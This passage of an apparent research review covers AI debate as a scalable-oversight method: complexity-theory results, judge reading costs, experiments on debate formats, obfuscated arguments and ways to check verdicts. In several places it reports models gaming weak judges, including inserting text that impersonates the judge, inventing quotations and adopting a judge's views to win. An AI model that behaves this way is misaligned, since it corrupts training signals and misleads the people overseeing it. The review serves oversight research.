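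This idea extends to debates of any polynomial length. Suppose the debater who is right always has a winning strategy that a polynomial-size circuit can carry out. Then each debater can submit a circuit, and the judge can run one against the other. The right debater's circuit beats anything the opponent submits, so the question is in S2P. So if PSPACE is larger than S2P, some long debates can be won only with strategies that no polynomial-size circuit can carry out. Trained models are circuits of fixed size, so debaters could in principle submit the models themselves, but the judge would then have to run the whole debate between them.

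### What could replace the opponent

Cai's theorem implies that if a valid one-exchange debate can settle a question, a randomized judge with a perfect solver for NP questions can settle it too, without either debater. The judge asks the solver questions like "Is there a no-side statement that beats all of these yes-side statements?" and never gives a wrong verdict.

However, this substitute judge has to trust the solver. When the solver answers "yes", it can show the statement it found for the judge to check, but it has nothing to show when it answers "no solution exists". Every verdict in Cai's algorithm depends on at least one such "no" answer, for example that nothing beats a particular sample.

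A dishonest solver can give false "no" answers, because they come without proof. Cai's algorithm begins with an arbitrary string for the yes-side and asks whether any no-statement beats it. If the solver falsely answers "no", the algorithm accepts, whatever the input. To make the algorithm reject a true claim, the solver can answer truthfully until the algorithm draws a random sample, then falsely deny that any yes-statement beats the sample. No other algorithm could avoid relying on unproved "no" answers unless NP equals coNP. If the checkable "yes" answers were enough, the record of a run would be a short certificate for its verdict, so unsatisfiable formulas would have short certificates.

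An opponent solves this problem, because anyone who knows a solution can easily expose a false "no". If the judge puts every question to two rival solvers and believes "yes" whenever either produces a valid solution, all the answers are correct as long as at least one solver is honest. The judge does not need to know which one. The judge can therefore run Cai's algorithm with two untrusted solvers, but only by questioning them many times. For a deterministic algorithm with an NP oracle, a single exchange is enough, since the judge can compare the two solvers' records of the computation. Nobody knows whether a single exchange is always enough for a randomized algorithm.

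The substitute has other drawbacks. It gives the judge a verdict without the statement that would have won the debate, and Fortnow proved that finding that statement is probably much harder. It also needs a great many NP queries, while the debate takes two statements and one decision. The queries are about the judge's reactions, so the solver needs an exact description of how the judge decides. For a human judge, the closest substitute for that description would be a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts, which Irving and colleagues suggest using to save human time. A solver searching for statements that beat all others would then be looking for whatever persuades that model.

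The more recent upper bound by Hirsch and Volkovich allows a judge that uses no randomness, if the solver can estimate how many statements beat a given one. The judge also has to trust the solver, because the solver can support a claim that many statements beat the given one by finding collisions under random hash functions, but has no comparable way to show that only a few do.

### Random statements and private questions

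Letting debaters choose their statements at random does not let one exchange settle more questions, although it can help them do better in particular games, such as matching pennies. The debater who is right can send a short list of statements in place of a random mixture, as in the protocol for estimating game values. Letting the judge toss coins does not let one exchange settle more questions either, as long as the probability of error stays bounded.

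Private questions from the judge make a much bigger difference, as in the refereed games described earlier, where one round of them is enough to reach PSPACE. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, reviews what is known about this and about a lone prover, which gives the following comparison for a judge who tosses coins:

| Messages | One debater | Two competing debaters |
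|---|---|---|
| Statements only | MA | S2P |
| A private question, then an answer | AM | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many, in private | PSPACE | EXP |

Adding an opponent makes the most difference in the middle row, because a single debater who answers one round of questions cannot settle all of PSPACE unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Gutoski lists the exact class for competing debaters as an open question when the number of messages is fixed at three or more.

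The private-question format probably would not work with a person as judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that Feige and Kilian's protocol, which is behind the PSPACE result, relies on algebraic techniques that do not relativize, so they break down if the verifier can consult an arbitrary oracle. These techniques need the judge's rule written out as a formula. A person's judgment is more like an oracle, which we can consult but not write out. The turn-taking debate does not need a formula, because we can work backwards from the last turn with any judge.

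### How little the judge has to read

A long debate would be of little use if the judge had to read all of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits that the judge must read from the input and the transcript together. The judge may choose each bit based on the previous ones, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. They proved that the problems for which O(log n) bits are enough, on inputs of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length advice string.

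The method is a form of cross-examination. In the question with three 40-bit statements, suppose the check H is a circuit with 2^20 gates, about a million. After the yes-debater has stated c, the debate continues for two more turns:

1. The no-debater writes down the value of every gate in H, ending with the output 0.
2. The yes-debater names one gate whose value is wrong.
3. The judge reads the 20-bit name of the gate, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs.

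If H outputs 0, the no-debater's list can be entirely correct, and any accusation fails. If H outputs 1, a list that ends in 0 must contain an error, and the yes-debater can find it. The judge reads 23 bits and checks one gate, instead of reading 120 bits of statements and evaluating a million gates. For a circuit of size s, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

For the converse, consider a judge who reads at most a·log₂ n bits. Where the judge looks can depend on earlier answers, but there are fewer than n^a places the judge could look across all possible answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the debaters can skip every other round, meaning those the judge would never look at, so the debate has polynomial length. The advice is a polynomial-size table that lists where the judge looks next after each answer.

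The judge can hardly read fewer bits. If the answer depends on each of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, which takes at least 20 reads. A judge who tosses coins and accepts an error of 1/3 still needs at least 17. Twenty is only the lower bound, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise their result by saying that a million-bit input takes around 20 reads however complex the problem is. Their method takes 43 reads on a million-bit input if the judge's check needs a circuit with n² gates, and 63 if it needs n³, both still tiny compared with the input. Showing that some problem in P needs even log₂ n + 6 reads would prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, but the best known lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n.

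This kind of cross-examination is impossible in a single simultaneous exchange, because the gate values describe the judge's check of both statements and neither debater knows the other's statement while writing. The debaters would need two more turns, one to list the values and one to point to an error. The judge could then decide any S2P contest by reading O(log n) bits.

### What the analogy takes for granted

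Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The results for a single exchange depend on the same idealizations.

The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, so the one who is right always finds a winning statement if there is one. Real debaters may miss it. Li and colleagues describe the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater can easily produce a false argument that an equally capable opponent cannot efficiently refute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists a solution to this problem among the things debate still needs, along with good human input and guarantees that training explores the possible strategies well enough.

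Human judges, unlike the theoretical judge, sometimes misapply the rule. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems right. Even rare errors matter when the opponent can look for them. Suppose the debaters' statements have 100 bits and the judge decides one pair in a billion wrongly, with the errors scattered at random. A statement that should beat every opposing statement then loses to about 10^21 of the 10^30 possible ones. An all-powerful opponent who can predict the honest statement will send one of these. If there are many good statements, the honest debater can protect itself by choosing among them at random, since any single opposing statement wrongly beats only about one in a billion of them. Randomizing does not enlarge the class, but it can make a given debate more robust.

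Li and colleagues point out that theoretical work on debate has usually treated human judgment as a black box that answers questions. The black box can make judgments that no algorithm reproduces, but each answer still counts as correct by definition.

Finally, the definition of S2P assumes that every question has a definite answer and that the debater who defends it has an irrefutable statement. A judge in a single exchange names a winner for any pair of statements, even when the question has no good answer or the table has neither a column of 1s nor a row of 0s, so the verdict doesn't show whether these assumptions hold. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Their example is a game that may be too long to resolve in a debate of 100 moves. A debater who claims that it is too long has to prove it by holding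 out for 100 moves while the other tries to win sooner. In a single exchange, that debater couldn't reply to the opponent's moves and would have to write out in advance a strategy that holds out against every possible line of play.

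## Choosing the format of an AI debate and checking the result

Anyone setting up an AI debate has to decide whether the debaters speak simultaneously or in turn, how many rounds they get, who picks the sides and how much the judge reads. In theory, a single simultaneous exchange can settle fewer questions than a longer debate. Experiments have rarely shown this difference, partly because most used questions that one good argument can settle.

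"Simultaneous" has a looser meaning in these experiments than in the definition of S2P. Neither debater can see what the other is writing in the current round, but both can see all earlier rounds, and most debates have three rounds. Only the one-round debates are limited to a single exchange, as in S2P.

### Simultaneous statements or turns

When debaters take turns, the last speaker can make a point that nobody answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested how much this helps, using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, four debater models and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 turn-taking debates, and in five pairs the second speaker won significantly more than half. The questions had no right answers, so there was no way to measure the judge's accuracy.

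Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did measure accuracy, on nine tasks with 128 questions each, and found no significant difference between debaters speaking simultaneously and taking turns. The two results are compatible. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If each order is equally common, average accuracy is 70%, the same as for a judge who is right 70% of the time in either order. But the first judge's verdict depends on who speaks second for at least a fifth of the questions.

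Simultaneous statements make this kind of bias easy to detect, because we can show the judge the same two statements in the opposite order. We can't do this with a debate in turns, because the second speaker's text answers the first speaker's.

The price is the loss of rebuttal. A second simultaneous round restores it, though neither side can answer the other's final statement.

### One round or several

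*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared short and long debates on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher on macro-F1 than when it heard only the proposer's defence. Macro-F1 weighs the judge's success on right and wrong answers equally. In those three pairings, removing the rebuttals made almost no difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases.

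The critic saw the proposed answer before writing, so even the short version was not simultaneous. The tasks also favoured short debates, because a wrong program can be refuted by giving an input on which it fails, and a judge who can trace the program needs nothing more. The theory also predicts that one message from the critic is enough for questions like this.

Letting the first debater reply to the critic can help when the judge is very weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. Training against the judge alone taught the model to fool it, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training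 on the true answers. Adding a reply to the critic brought no further benefit with this judge. But when the experimenters stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fifty words, the reply brought results close to those of the normal judge without a reply.

Earlier experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates between models trained for each length. These results don't rule out small effects, because a task with 128 questions measures accuracy only to within about 9 percentage points.

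Early results with human debaters were less promising. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text argue for a right and a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them. Adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

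Results improved in 2023, when Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debates between skilled humans helped the judges, while debates between copies of GPT-4 did not, as Kenton and colleagues recount. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate a text hidden from the judge, using three rounds of simultaneous arguments and a tool that marked genuine quotations as verified. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Some of this gain probably came from the quotations, since the judges had no other access to the text. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

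A reasonable starting point is therefore one answer and one critique, plus a reply if the judge can't check the critique. This applies to tasks like the ones tested. The experiments provide little evidence about questions such as the exact number of primes below 2^40, for which a long debate should matter according to the theory.

### Assigned or freely chosen sides

If the debaters are assigned sides, one of them always has to defend a false answer. Assigning sides matches Russell and Sundaram's definition of S2P, while letting debaters choose their sides is closer to Canetti's.

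Kenton and colleagues tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. They compared this with a single adviser that also defended its own answer. The judges believed the lone adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, they were much better at noticing a wrong answer and a little worse at accepting a right one. If the verdicts are used as training rewards, this is usually a good trade, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

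If both debaters choose freely, they may choose the same answer, in which case nobody looks for its flaws. They may also choose what they expect the judge to like. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, models that read a description of a judge with opposing views often abandoned their own position and defended the judge's, but they rarely switched without the description. Debaters who choose their sides should therefore know as little as possible about the judge. However, models in the same experiment argued more persuasively for positions that matched their earlier answers, which is a reason to allow some choice.

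### How much the judge reads

Without a word limit, a debater can win by writing long messages. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's messages grew much longer during training, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge preferred long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations. A tool like the one Khan and colleagues used catches these automatically.

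People can judge claims more accurately after reading a short debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three simultaneous rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the basic debate condition, judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards, which is still only 8 points better than guessing. The experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which helps to explain the low starting figure. A single adviser produced no improvement.

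In the same work, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

How a judge uses the text matters as much as the text's length. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objection. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, verified its conclusions in 67–82% of the reviewed cases when only the proposer argued, but in 16–31% when a critic was present.

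A cooperative format may work better than debate for judges who can't arbitrate between two opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that when two advisers resolved their disagreement step by step, the weakest judge gained 6.3% over debate, while stronger judges lost 2.8% and 3.7%.

### When the winning argument is out of reach

A real debater may fail to find a winning statement even if one exists. Kenton and colleagues saw a version of this problem in practice. Their critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they trained it on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

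Long debates are also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into parts, at least one of which must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

Suppose Alice claims that a number N is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each. Bob can run a quick test that shows N is not prime, but he can't find its factors. Alice splits the range of possible divisors in half and claims that neither half contains one. Bob has to challenge one half, which Alice splits again, and so on about a thousand times. Bob is almost certain to choose a half without a divisor at some point. From then on Alice's claims are true, and she wins. Under this splitting rule, Bob would have to factor N to win reliably, even though the original question was easy.

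A single simultaneous exchange avoids this trap because nobody splits anything. But Bob cannot point out a flaw in an argument he has not seen, so the judge has to find an error hidden in a long argument without his help. This is a strong reason to keep statements short enough for the judge to check completely.

Researchers have proposed several longer formats for debaters with limited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, one debater writes out the entire argument in steps a person could judge, the other challenges a step, and the judge checks only that step. Both sides can play honestly with reasonable effort, but the argument must be short enough to write out. If each claim rests on 99 others, the third level down alone contains 970,299 claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version for computations that use random coin tosses, in which one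 debater states the probability of each next step and the other can stop the debate to dispute it. Neither format fits in one exchange, because the challenger has to see the steps before disputing one.

Prover–estimator debate still splits the claim but changes the opponent's task. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits the claim and Bob gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's number is too high or too low. In the example with N, Bob can say that each half is about as likely as not to contain a divisor. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so on average she can't gain by challenging him. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

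This protection makes it harder for honest provers to win. Bob can defeat a correct argument by giving many of its parts slightly too low probabilities, so Alice needs an argument whose conclusion still holds after such small changes. If she has none, she loses even when she is right. The guarantee against false claims also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

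The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues removes the last two limitations. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 (about 26%) chance of catching an error. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her argument, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The rules let him win at once by showing that her argument is that fragile.

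Each paper can be a claim with its own supporting claims, and Bob's chance of reaching a false one shrinks with each level. If the chance is at least 1/4 at each level, it is at least 1/64 after three levels, and 293 repetitions catch a false claim with probability above 99%. Without sampling, someone would have to check all 970,299 claims at the bottom. An honest debater can follow a fixed strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgments as answers from a black box.

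This protocol also needs several turns, but a single-level version nearly fits the one-exchange format. Bob's sampling takes no special knowledge, so the judge could do it. Alice would send her list of papers, and the judge would check a few at random.

### Doing without a second debater

Debate works only if the two models really oppose each other, they have similar abilities, and one of them argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that we can count on these conditions and propose questioning a single untrusted model instead. Their main method needs a computation whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgments it uses were wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the result can be false only when more than 1% of the judgments are wrong, and 459 random checks would then find at least one wrong judgment with probability above 99%.

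The model must not be able to adjust its answers to suit the checks. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent this by saving the model's state after it has worked out its answers. The judge asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next, so no answer can depend on the other questions. In a small experiment where an image classifier supplied the judgments, checking a computation that used up to 67 million judgments took a median of about 76. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the judge does not reset.

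Neither method works for every computation. If the result depends on every judgment being right, no efficient judge can verify it with one untrusted model. Debate can still help, because an opponent who knows where the error is can point to it. If nobody knows where it is, the black-box limit that Li and colleagues proved also applies to debate.

### Checking a one-exchange verdict

The easiest check is to show the judge the same two statements in the opposite order. Khan and colleagues did this for every debate with an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues found that swapping the order did not change average accuracy, so random ordering is enough for comparing formats. But if someone will act on a single verdict and swapping the order changes the winner, the debate has not settled the question.

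The next step is to swap the debaters' sides. In their simultaneous debates of 2025, Carro and colleagues had each model argue both sides of every question, and OpenAI's o3 won over 70% of the time against the other models. If the same model wins whichever answer it defends, the verdict reflects its skill. Using two copies of one model removes most of this effect.

Fresh statements give the most informative test, and they are easy to use in simultaneous debate. Neither statement answers the other, so we can ask each side for eight statements and judge all 64 pairs. The results fill in a small part of the table from the definition of S2P. If one yes-statement beats all eight no-statements, it may be irrefutable. If every statement on both sides loses to something, the contest looks more like matching pennies, and the original verdict may have depended on which two statements were paired.

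A statement that wins all its pairings needs a second test against new opposing statements, because we selected it for winning. If it wins 59 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that it loses to fewer than 5% of the statements this opponent produces. A stronger opponent might still find a statement that beats it.

Several judges are better than one, provided they vote independently. In the 2026 human experiments, Carro and colleagues found that group votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, and AI panels that had to reach a consensus became less accurate. Larger AI panels were not significantly better than panels of three. Disagreement among judges is also a useful warning, and it is common. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025)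 was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions.

Human judges' confidence is also somewhat useful for predicting whether they are right. In the pooled results of Carro and colleagues, accuracy was 61.3% for all judgments and 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold, so the rest would need another method.

All these checks can pass when the judge has a consistent blind spot. Finding one requires mixing in questions with known answers that the debaters can't tell from the real ones. A hundred such questions measure accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 to within about 5. The judge should also answer these questions without a debate, because a format that scores 79% is harmful if the judge scores 85% alone. Elasky and colleagues also recommend comparing the critic with the judge before relying on debate, and reading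 transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says.
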